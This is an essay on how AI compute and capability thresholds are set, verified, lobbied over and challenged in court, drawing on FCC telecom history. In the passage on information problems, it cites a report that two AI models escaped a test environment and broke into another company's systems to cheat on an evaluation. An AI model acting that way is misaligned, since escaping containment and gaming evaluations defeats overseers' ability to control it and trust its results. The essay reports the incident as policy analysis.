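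This is why outside verification, one of the criteria in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025), matters for California's yearly recommendations. The company that rents out the chips can calculate the most computation a developer could have done, but may not know how much it actually did. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each rated at 10^15 operations per second. At full speed they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total would be 6.2 × 10^25. Without more detailed records, the rental company can't tell whether the model passed 10^26. If the developer had rented only 10,000 chips, the total would have been below 10^26 even at full speed, so the company would know that the model hadn't passed it.

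The cloud company may also not know how much of the rented computing time was used for training and how much for experiments or serving customers. If a developer owns its data centres, the regulator has no cloud company to ask. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made cloud companies identify their customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 left out this requirement, which might have given the regulator information independent of the developers.

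A regulator considering a lower threshold also needs to know about models below the current one. The FCC had the same gap because it required annual accounts from the incumbents but not from their competitors. The AI Office can fill the gap, since it can question any provider of a general-purpose model. SB 53 puts its reporting duties on frontier developers, so California would have to rely on public information and what companies volunteer.

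### Why capability is easier to dispute

A capability threshold gives a developer much more to dispute than a compute threshold, where it can argue about which operations count. Someone has to choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, the score that counts as dangerous, and whether to test the model before or after its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. The developer usually runs the tests itself, or supplies the model and technical help to outsiders who run them.

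The effort that testers make can decide the result. Suppose a law applies to any model that can solve half of a set of difficult laboratory problems, and a certain model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the share it solves at least once in n attempts is:

1 − 0.9^n

With one attempt per problem the model solves 10% of them, and with ten it solves 65%. It passes the halfway mark at the seventh attempt. A tester who stops at five and a tester who goes on to ten will put the same model on different sides of the threshold, and both will have reported honestly. (Real problems vary in difficulty, so the rise would be less smooth.)

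A high test score is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, provided the model hasn't seen the answers, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard to bring the ability out. This favours the developer under a capability threshold, because a weak test gives the developer the result it wants and the regulator has to do better work to contradict it. Under a rebuttable presumption like the EU's, the developer has to show that the model lacks an ability, which is much harder to do convincingly than showing that it has one.

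The ratchet effect gives developers a reason to limit their testing. A company that tests thoroughly will find more of its models' dangerous abilities and take on more duties. It will also show the regulator how to test every developer more thoroughly next time, including that company. A competitor that tests lightly avoids all this, at least until something goes wrong.

It is hard to say how strong the effect is in AI. Developers like to advertise high scores, so they are more likely to hold back on tests of dangerous abilities than on general ones. A company that tells customers its model is the best in the world will also have trouble claiming to the Commission that it has fallen behind.

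Outsiders rarely learn enough to judge how good a test was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that public information seldom gives a test's exact conditions or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Developers who give outsiders deeper access can still influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

Laffont and Tirole's company knew its own costs, but a developer may not know what its model can do, and the model can interfere with testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Making developers disclose what they know doesn't help with abilities they haven't discovered, so somebody also has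 to look for those abilities.

### New powers and 36 evaluators

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate models, whereas the FCC relied on voluntary answers for ten years. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

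It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Employees often have information a regulator needs, and they don't always share their employer's reasons for hiding it. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report on what AI company employees have disclosed, in anonymized and aggregated form.

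The Office has far fewer people than its powers suggest. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from 2 August, but Stan puts the Office's model evaluation unit at 36 staff. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 77 models above the EU threshold by the end of this year, or more than two for each member of the unit. The Office cannot test them all thoroughly. It will have to pick a few and accept the developers' own results for the rest, or bring in outside evaluators.

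The European Commission seems to be preparing for the second option. It held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Auditors

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do for AI safety roughly what accountants do for company finances. Auditors would see confidential material, including how a company divides its compute between projects, and would publish their conclusions without revealing that material. This access would settle most disputes about whether a model had passed a compute threshold. It would help less with disputes about capability, though under the proposal auditors could choose their own tests instead of checking the company's.

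The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for the most advanced developers in the near term, gives auditors more access and has them examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, so for now a regulator can use an audit to catch mistakes and careless claims, but not to rule out such deception.

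Audit findings would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update to the model. The FCC's 1999 rules had no such provision, so an incumbent could keep its pricing freedom after its competitor had left the market.

Auditors have information problems of their own. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, it can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, other ways of paying auditors, and a body to supervise them. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models and might get more business from compulsory audits, but the safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

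Two states have started to build such a system. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) adds that the Illinois law signed in July goes further by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers. Illinois will therefore create immediate demand for auditors, and the quality of the first audits will depend on how many competent auditors exist.

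California trusts companies to manage risks because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then check what the companies say. The Carnegie report published in November 2026 by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others supports this approach, but concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

Regulators and developers draw on the same people, including the report's contributors. Since finishing their work on it, one has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

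## How incumbents influence the threshold

A company can gain influence without asking for anything when people move between regulators and developers. Companies also lobby openly for particular thresholds. A developer may want a higher compute threshold so that its own models fall below it, or a lower one so that smaller rivals have to carry the same duties. Either change can amount to regulatory capture. Self-interest is harder to spot in a request for a lower threshold, because it tends to look like support for regulation, while a request for a higher one tends to look like opposition.

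### Who gains from moving it

Suppose safety duties cost $5 million a year whatever the size of the company. A leading developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a rival with $50 million would spend 10%. Suppose also that the threshold currently covers only the leader. If the regulator raises the threshold above the leader's models, the leader saves $5 million a year. If the regulator lowers it to include the rival, the leader's costs stay the same, but the rival may have to charge more or release fewer models. If the leader then wins customers worth more than $5 million a year in profit, it gains more from the lower threshold than from an exemption. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs".

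A developer far above the threshold is already subject to the rules, so lowering the threshold at its request would not add to its compliance costs. The request alone would not show whether the developer is sincerely worried about smaller models or hopes to burden the companies that make them.

AT&T fought for years to make MCI publish its prices, and in 1993 it asked the FCC to stop classifying AT&T itself as dominant. A leading AI developer is less likely to escape regulation this way, because a threshold that follows the frontier will cover it whatever the exact number. It has more reason to care about how heavy the duties are than about the number, which matters most to developers just above or below it.

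### What the theories predict

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. In one test, he examined a numerical threshold, the maximum truck weight that American states allowed in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where many farmers owned trucks, and lower where railways competed with trucks by carrying freight over short distances. On this theory, a handful of AI developers should usually get their way against the public.

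In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole added asymmetric information to the account of regulatory capture. A legislature depends on an agency to find out a company's costs. The agency can hide what it finds but can't invent evidence. If a telephone line costs €10 a month and the legislature believes it might cost €14, the company would pay up to €4 a month for the agency's silence. The legislature can reward the agency for reporting, or set terms that leave the company less to gain from silence. A group therefore has the most power when it benefits from officials not knowing something. In AI, this suggests looking for capture in testing standards and reporting rules more than in the compute threshold, which anyone can read.

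Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes two meanings of regulatory capture. In the broad sense, it is any process by which special interests affect what governments do. In the narrow sense, it is a regulated monopoly's manipulation of the agency that supervises it. Dal Bó also covers means of influence other than payment, such as threats and the prospect of an industry job, so the side with the most money need not win. Most lobbying over AI thresholds has so far targeted legislators, so it counts as capture only in the broad sense, if at all.

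### Campaign money and the price of a line

After 1996, state commissions in the US set the monthly price at which incumbents had to lease their lines to competitors. Federal law told them to base it on cost. At the end of 2002 a line cost less than $3 in downtown Chicago, $7.70 in Manhattan and $12.14 in Houston, and de Figueiredo and Edwards (2005), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, doubted that costs could explain such differences. (An economics journal published their study in 2007.)

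Researchers collected more than 53,000 campaign contributions, worth over $22 million, from the telecom industry to candidates for state legislatures. Incumbents wanted high lease prices and entrants wanted low ones. For each state and each two-year election cycle from 1997 to 2002, the researchers compared the entrants' share of the money with the lease price in the state's densest areas at the end of the cycle, which gave them 133 observations. State commissions, not legislators, set the prices, but legislatures have some influence over commissions through budgets, appointments and hearings.

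The entrants' share of the money made no difference in comparisons between states, but it had a clear effect within each state over time, after allowing for national trends. When their share rose by 10 percentage points, the price fell by about 4%, or roughly 60 cents a month. Only money from the current cycle mattered, not money from the previous one, which looks more like payment for a particular decision than a long-term relationship.

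The comparison over time is better because states differ in many lasting ways, but it leaves at most three observations per state. A commission that became keener on competition might have lowered prices and also encouraged entrants to spend more in the state. The researchers accounted for which party controlled the commission, the legislature and the governor's office. They calculated that hidden factors would have to be more than five times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. They also tried to rule out reverse causation by replacing the entrants' share with a cruder measure, but they built that measure by sorting the same shares into thirds, so it was hardly independent.

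Studies of campaign money in general find much smaller effects. A Cato Institute research brief concluded that, on average, companies do not benefit when a candidate they funded wins. Both findings could be right, because a legislator affects a company in many small ways, while the price of a leased line moved money directly from one group of companies to another, as both groups knew.

Either entrants or incumbents could gain, depending on which contributed more. *The Market for Legislative Influence over Regulatory Policy*, a later study of the same industry, found that companies gave defensively, in response to their rivals' contributions, so some of the money must have cancelled out. This offsetting effect would be weaker in AI, where nobody with comparable funds stands to lose when a safety rule is loosened. De Figueiredo and Edwards urge caution in applying their result to national politics,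 and AI has had far too few threshold decisions for anyone to repeat their study.

### Germany's exemption for a new network

In 2005 Deutsche Telekom announced a fast broadband network for up to 50 German cities, at a cost of about €3 billion. It wanted a promise that it would not have to share the network with competitors. The German state and its development bank still owned nearly a third of the company.

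From February 2007, Parliament's amendment to the telecom law left "new markets" normally free of regulation. The regulator could step in only if competition would otherwise suffer in the long run. The law described a new market as one whose products differed substantially from existing ones, which suited the network Deutsche Telekom was building, although the law did not name the company.

The European Commission opened a case against Germany over the exemption within days. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in December 2009, when the exemption had been in force for almost three years. Under EU law, the national regulator decides case by case whether a market needs regulation, and the German parliament had restricted that judgement in advance. The Court did not say whether the new network needed regulation.

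Deutsche Telekom had a reasonable argument. A company may not build an expensive network if rivals can rent it cheaply as soon as it works, and the Commission warns in its own guidelines against regulating new markets too early. But Deutsche Telekom could have made this argument to the regulator, which would have heard from competitors and given reasons for its decision. Instead, it got a general rule from the government, which was also its largest shareholder. This is good evidence of influence, though it doesn't prove that the policy was wrong.

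### Verizon wins on a tie

In December 2004 Verizon asked the FCC to stop applying common-carrier rules, such as the duty to serve all customers on reasonable terms, to broadband services it sold mainly to businesses. Under the forbearance law, the FCC had until 19 March 2006 to refuse. One of its five seats was empty, and the four commissioners split two to two along party lines. The FCC did not refuse in time, so the petition took effect automatically.

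The FCC issued no order, so it gave no official reasons, and the extent of the relief depended on what Verizon had written in its petition and later letters. Competitors challenged the outcome in court, but in December 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington held that there was no FCC decision to review, because Congress had granted the petition through the deadline it wrote into the law. AT&T and other incumbents had meanwhile asked for similar relief, and in October 2007 the FCC granted much of it and explained its decision.

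Because of the default, Verizon needed only two votes to prevent a majority against it, while its opponents needed three. For AI thresholds, the default currently favours anyone who wants to keep the existing number. In California, a company that wants to keep 10^26 only has to stop a bill from passing. In the EU, a company that wants to keep the current threshold only has to persuade the Commission to wait.

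The tie also left no public reasoning to examine. When a regulator explains its decision, outsiders can compare the explanation with the evidence, as the courts did when the FCC refused Verizon's other petition. When a petition succeeds by default, they can't tell whether Verizon won because it had the better argument or because it had enough allies.

### How SB 53 lost its adjustable definition

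The July 2025 version of California's bill would have let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, starting no later than January 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The definition had to target well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General could propose a response to the legislature but could not add them to the definition. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups.

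By September legislators had changed both provisions. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists how they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. They had also dropped compulsory independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

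The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, safety groups and labour organisations supported it. The committee met on 11 September, six days after the date of the new text, and warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

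Concern about burden could justify a higher revenue threshold. Nothing important about startups or training compute changed between July and September, so the new figure probably came from bargaining, though bargaining can reveal real information about costs. Developers with revenue below $500 million kept some duties.

The same concern does little to explain why the Attorney General lost his power, since the July text already stopped him from adding small developers. He could have raised the compute threshold as training runs grew. He could also have changed the test to cover a leading developer whose best models used less than 10^26 operations. Removing the power protected large developers from unwelcome surprises, but it also removed the quickest way to correct an outdated number. One can defend the change on the ground that elected legislators should decide whom a law covers. (Californians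 elect their Attorney General too.)

At least one large developer wanted more flexibility than the final bill offered. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", warned that it might miss some powerful models, and said that regulators should be able to update the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the loss of the Attorney General's power, but says the yearly advice still makes the definitions somewhat adaptable. The definitions will adapt only if the legislature acts on that advice.

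### New York and Brussels

New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act with a different definition of a large developer, based on spending at least $100 million on compute. New York's procedure lets a governor negotiate substantial changes at signing, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought the act might move closer to California's at that stage. The final amendments of March 2026 did move it closer, bringing in the $500 million revenue test.

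The new test probably helps well-funded newcomers most. A startup that has spent $300 million on training and earns $40 million a year would have been a large developer under the old definition but is not under the new one. An established company that earns $5 billion from other products and trains one model for $80 million would be one only under the new definition. The established leaders are covered under both tests, but they did gain from the lower fines and from having to follow one set of definitions instead of two.

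Consistency with California is a good reason for all of these changes, and it would have appealed to legislators even if no company had lobbied them. It doesn't explain why New York gave up its stricter terms instead of asking California to tighten its own, although California's law was already in force by the time New York amended the act.

In Europe, national governments have argued on behalf of their companies. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The three governments lost, and the final Act included the 10^25 threshold. By 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher one.

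Their own companies would not have benefited most. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made more than half of the models on Epoch AI's list above 10^25, and nearly all the listed models were below 10^26. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 that summer, it would have released most of the American models as well, at least until the next generation. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, also supported a revision. A higher threshold could help national champions and still be the right way to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

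### The draft federal bill

Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that it would require independent safety evaluations of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. But it would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

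Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed the draft's origin in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He described the draft as the framework's ideas turned into legislative language and said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices.

David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the threshold, in effect accusing Anthropic of raising its rivals' costs. The day after the leak, he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he argued that 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the leading models, and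 that established laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Sacks has a point about the compute figure. At the rate of chip improvement Epoch measures, Heim and Koessler's $7 million for 10^25 operations would now be around $3 million, which many startups can afford. But the revenue and spending tests would be the main reason startups were exempt. If the draft kept those tests, as Cimino's description suggests, a startup could train well above 10^25 operations without taking on any duties. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED suggested that a handful of promising ones might. A company that size is a startup mainly because it is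 young, but more companies will pass a fixed dollar amount as the industry grows, so Sacks's "eventually" is fair.

Anthropic did not originate the idea of combining compute with company size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had published a proposal to base frontier rules on the developer instead of the model, for example on the developer's total yearly spending on AI research or compute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also added a revenue test for frontier developers and kept the compute threshold at 10^26.

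Safety advocates objected to the duties but said little about the compute figure. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, independent evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm to the developer.

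The test would also require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators could accept payment from the developer they examined, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

The most important criticism for revising the rules is that the draft is too rigid. It would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Hashim, it would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act would also override similar state laws, but it would let officials adjust its threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked for rules that regulators could update,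 so the lack of such a provision in the draft is hard to explain as a matter of principle.

Cimino defended some of the choices. He wrote that the figures for damage and deaths came from California law, and that the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He also said it was probably time to reconsider those figures, and promised new wording on state laws. Hashim accepts that parts of the draft improve on the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

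The draft fits more than one explanation. It has broad coverage and duties that a large company could easily meet, as one would expect from an incumbent trying to burden its rivals. But the revenue and spending tests would spare most of those rivals, and the limits on blocking models would protect every developer equally. Hashim and Mowshowitz suspect a defensive motive, because the federal government had already acted against Anthropic and the company may have feared it would do so again. That motive is still self-interested, but it has little to do with where the threshold lies. Laffont and Tirole's theory also fits, because the draft is weakest on who gets to learn what about a model, while its compute figure is stricter than that in any American law.

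### Telling lobbying from a sound argument

The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists wrong. Similarly, a company's interest in a threshold is a reason to check its argument, but it isn't evidence for or against that argument.

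One way to check for incumbent influence is to list the companies between the old threshold and the new one. If the change exempts a single developer that lobbied for it, or adds only the rivals of one that did, it needs a very good public justification. If it affects a dozen companies with opposing interests, any one of them is less likely to have captured the regulator.

Another test is whether the reason given for a change justifies all of it. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $100 million and 0.4% for one earning $500 million, so a legislature could use the figure to defend one threshold over the other. The legislature could also give mid-sized companies more time or simpler forms instead of exempting them. Developers have been complying with SB 53 since January 2026, so California could now ask them what compliance costs and compare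 their answers with the predictions of the bill's opponents.

It also helps to know whether a company makes the same argument when it goes against the company's interests. A developer probably isn't arguing from principle if it calls for flexible rules when it thinks a threshold is too high, but for legal certainty when officials might tighten its own duties. Support from people without a financial stake makes an argument more credible, as Bengio's support does for revising the EU threshold.

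The strongest evidence would come from comparing places with similar facts but different amounts of lobbying, as de Figueiredo and Edwards did with telephone lines. That is difficult while California, New York and Illinois all use the same two numbers. Lobbying records are of limited help because they usually show which bills a company lobbied on, but not which clauses. Similarly, the California committee's September analysis lists the groups for and against SB 53 and more than a dozen changes, but not who requested each change.

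## How court challenges delay or overturn revisions

A company that fails to persuade a regulator or legislature can challenge the decision in court. Judges ask whether the regulator had the legal power to set the threshold, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, and they rarely choose a threshold themselves. A regulator can lose on any of these grounds even if its threshold is sensible.

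### What a court can do to a threshold

Suppose a regulator lowers a compute threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations, and a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 sues. If the court upholds the change, the developer must comply with the rules. If the court annuls the change ("vacates" it, in US usage), the old threshold returns and the developer doesn't have to comply. The court can also send the decision back to the regulator for better reasons but leave the new threshold in force in the meantime, so the developer must comply even though it won the case.

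The developer can also ask the court to suspend the new threshold until it rules. A suspension may help the developer as much as winning would, because training runs are growing so quickly that, after a two-year case, it may matter little whether the threshold was 10^26 or a third of that.

The outcome of a challenge depends heavily on the standard of review, meaning how closely judges examine the regulator's decision. Suppose the regulator chose a threshold of 3 × 10^25 and the developer's experts make a good case that 6 × 10^25 would have been better. In a full appeal on the merits, the judges can agree with the experts and overturn the decision. If the judges ask only whether a reasonable regulator could have chosen 3 × 10^25, the developer will probably lose, because both numbers are defensible.

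The number of lawsuits is a much weaker predictor of whether a threshold will survive in court. In June 2006 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected ten combined challenges to a single set of FCC thresholds, brought by companies that thought them too high and others that thought them too low. But one successful challenge is enough to overturn a rule, as had happened to the FCC three times in the previous seven years.

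### Four attempts at one rule

Those lawsuits concerned the duty of incumbent telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left the FCC to decide which parts. The agency had to consider, among other things, whether going without a part would "impair" a competitor's ability to offer service, a word Congress did not define. A good deal of money depended on the definition, because leasing these parts cost less than buying the incumbents' special access lines, which competitors could often use instead.

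In August 1996 the FCC decided that any increase in a competitor's costs, or any loss of quality, was an impairment. The Supreme Court rejected this in January 1999 because the FCC had ignored whether a competitor could build the part itself or get it from another company, and because even a trivial extra cost met the test. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later wrote that the justices had thrown out the entire rule listing the parts.

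Later in 1999 the FCC tried again, requiring that a competitor's ability to offer service be "materially" diminished without access to a part. The list of parts hardly changed, and incumbents still had to lease most of them everywhere in the country. In *US Telecom Assn v. FCC* (2002), the D.C. Circuit sent the rules back to the FCC. The court pointed out that the FCC had found three or more competitors carrying traffic between exchanges in 47 of the 50 largest areas, yet had still ordered leasing there. The judges also wanted the FCC to separate the costs that a newcomer faces in any business from those connected with a natural monopoly, where building a second network would be wasteful.

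Under the third version, in 2003, the test was whether entering a market would be "uneconomic" without the leased part. The FCC knew that conditions varied from place to place but lacked the data to tell where they differed, so it let state commissions make exceptions for the switches that route calls. A state had to end switch leasing in any market where at least three competitors had their own switches. According to Light Reading's *Courts Overrule FCC Again* (2004), the FCC commissioners split three to two over the plan.

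In March 2004 the D.C. Circuit annulled much of this version too, in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). The court held that Congress had given the decision to the FCC, which could not pass it on to state officials. It also found the word "uneconomic" too vague, since entry might be uneconomic for a badly run company and profitable for a well-run one. The court sent a few other parts of the order back to the FCC without annulling them, and delayed the annulments for 60 days, or longer if it was still considering a request for a rehearing. It said this short deadline was justified because the FCC had failed to write lawful rules in eight years.

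Incumbents' shares rose on the news. Converge Digest reported that the court refused to extend the delay, and the Justice Department advised the Supreme Court not to take the case. That summer AT&T, which leased lines and switches to sell local service, said it would stop seeking new residential customers. The FCC ordered a temporary freeze on existing leases, and the incumbents went back to court, claiming that this revived the annulled rules. The FCC replied that the freeze was only a short-term measure. Companies had begun leaving the market before the FCC had written replacement rules.

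The FCC released the fourth version in February 2005. The test was now whether a "reasonably efficient" competitor could do without the leased part, and for most lines the FCC decided this using numerical thresholds. The D.C. Circuit upheld the whole order in *Covad Communications Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), ten years and four months after the Act took effect.

### The line-count test

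The FCC counted the business lines each telephone exchange served and the competitors that had equipment there connected to their own fibre. Many business lines meant a lot of potential revenue, and rival fibre showed that a competitor had already judged the area worth the investment. Once an exchange reached the thresholds, incumbents no longer had to lease the lines at the low regulated price.

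| Type of line | Business lines | Competitors with fibre | How the two combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1 between exchanges | 38,000 | 4 | Either, at both ends |
| DS-3 between exchanges | 24,000 | 3 | Either, at both ends |
| DS-1 into buildings | 60,000 | 4 | Both |
| DS-3 into buildings | 38,000 | 4 | Both |

The DS-1 thresholds were stricter because a DS-1 carries less traffic and earns less, so competitors are less likely to build their own. Where leasing continued, the FCC also limited a competitor to ten DS-1s and one DS-3 per building, since a company needing more could afford to install fibre.

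As with compute, the result could depend on how lines were counted. A DS-1 carries 24 calls at once, and the FCC counted it as 24 business lines. An exchange with 15,000 ordinary business lines and 1,000 DS-1s would have had 39,000 lines under this method, enough to end the leasing of both kinds of line between it and a similar exchange. If each DS-1 had counted as one line, the exchange would have had 16,000 and fallen below every threshold in the table. State commissions and courts spent the next few years on disputes about such counts.

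The incumbents complained that the FCC had ended mandatory leasing only where competition was already extraordinary. The competitors wanted it to examine conditions building by building, which the FCC had rejected as unworkable. The D.C. Circuit upheld the thresholds because they were not "patently unreasonable", meaning that they had no relation to the problem. The FCC had shown that, among exchanges above the higher line-count threshold for DS-1 links between exchanges, more than two-thirds had attracted at least four competitors with fibre. It admitted that line counts were an imperfect match for competition and explained why each alternative was worse.

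In the 2005 order, which survived, the FCC itself fixed the market area and the count and gave the reasons for them, as the court had told it to. The order's bright-line test does not explain its survival on its own, because the 2003 order also contained numbers, such as the three competing switches, and did not survive. The 2003 order had left state commissions almost free to define the market in which to count the switches, so its numbers constrained their decisions very little.

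The FCC also gave up the rule that incumbents disliked most, ending the leasing of switches for residential and small-business service nationwide. Competitors had a year to adjust, with a surcharge of a dollar a month. None of the three judges who had decided both the 2002 and 2004 cases sat in 2006. Soon fewer companies had the money to fight, since incumbents had bought AT&T and MCI.

The bright-line test probably helped, since it gave the judges something definite to compare with the evidence. But surviving in court shows only that a regulator explained its threshold adequately, not that the threshold worked. In 2001 the same court upheld the special access test, which the FCC later called a poor proxy for competition.

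By the time the litigation ended, it mattered less who had won. Tardiff (2021), in *Ex Ante Regulation of Digital Platforms*, reports that competitors served about 30 million lines in June 2006, only 36% of them over their own networks. By June 2018 they served 63 million, with 92% over their own networks and 3% over leased lines into homes and offices. Nuechterlein and Shelanski recall enormous uncertainty and "stratospheric legal bills".

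Like the FCC, a regulator defending a compute threshold would need a clear measure and evidence for the number it chose. Operations are at least as countable as telephone lines, so the harder task would be producing evidence like the two-thirds figure. The regulator could, for example, test a sample of models above and below the threshold and publish the share that showed a dangerous ability. Without such evidence, a court might accept that the threshold is clear but still question why it was set at that level.

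### Media ownership and the duty to keep justifying a rule

The FCC could have left its leasing rules alone once a court had approved them, but the 1996 Act required it to review its media ownership limits every two years. Each time, it had to decide whether each limit was still necessary given the state of competition, and repeal or modify any that no longer served the public interest. In 2004 Congress changed the interval to four years.

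One of these rules, from 1975, barred a company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same city. In 2003 the FCC replaced it with looser limits, based partly on a formula for measuring the diversity of local news. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia suspended the new limits before they took effect and rejected them in June 2004. The court agreed that a complete ban had become outdated, but it faulted the formula for giving every television station in a city equal weight. In the New York area, this meant that a community college's station counted for more than the company that owned *The New York Times*.

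The FCC loosened the ban again after its next review, and in 2011 the same court annulled the change because the FCC had not given the public a proper chance to comment. In 2016 the court criticised the FCC for failing to finish the review it had begun in 2010. The FCC then kept the ban, but repealed it in 2017 under a new majority. It lost in court again in 2019, when the judges held that the agency had not properly examined the effect on ownership by women and minorities.

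In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that last ruling. The FCC had asked for data on minority and female ownership and received very little. The justices held that the FCC could make a reasonable judgement from the evidence it had, without commissioning its own studies. The repeal could then take effect, almost 17 years after the FCC and the appeals court had agreed that the ban was out of date.

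Litigation resumed over the next review, which the FCC completed in December 2023 after broadcasters had asked a court to speed it up. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in St. Louis struck down a ban on owning two of the four most-watched television stations in a local market, but gave the FCC 90 days to justify it better. The court also struck down an attempt to close a loophole, because it read the review law as allowing the FCC to loosen its rules but not to tighten them. It upheld the limits on radio ownership.

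A regulator that must regularly justify a rule therefore makes a new decision that can be challenged in court each time, even when it leaves the rule unchanged. The duty can be useful, since without it the FCC might never have reconsidered a rule from 1975. But the reviews came due faster than the courts could resolve the challenges, and the FCC ended up merging two of them. The duty also favored loosening rules over tightening them. If an AI law similarly required officials to review only whether existing duties were still necessary, it could let them raise a compute threshold but not lower it, whatever they learned about small models.

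California has mostly avoided this problem because its yearly report is only advisory, which leaves developers little to challenge. The 2021 decision is also encouraging for an American agency that might have to set a threshold from rough estimates of training compute. The agency would have to disclose the gaps in its evidence, but it could act before filling all of them.

### Full appeals in Britain

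American judges in these cases mostly asked whether the FCC had been reasonable. British review went further until 2017, because the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court whose panels can include economists, decided appeals against the telecom regulator, Ofcom, on their merits. EU law at the time also required national appeal bodies to take the merits into account.

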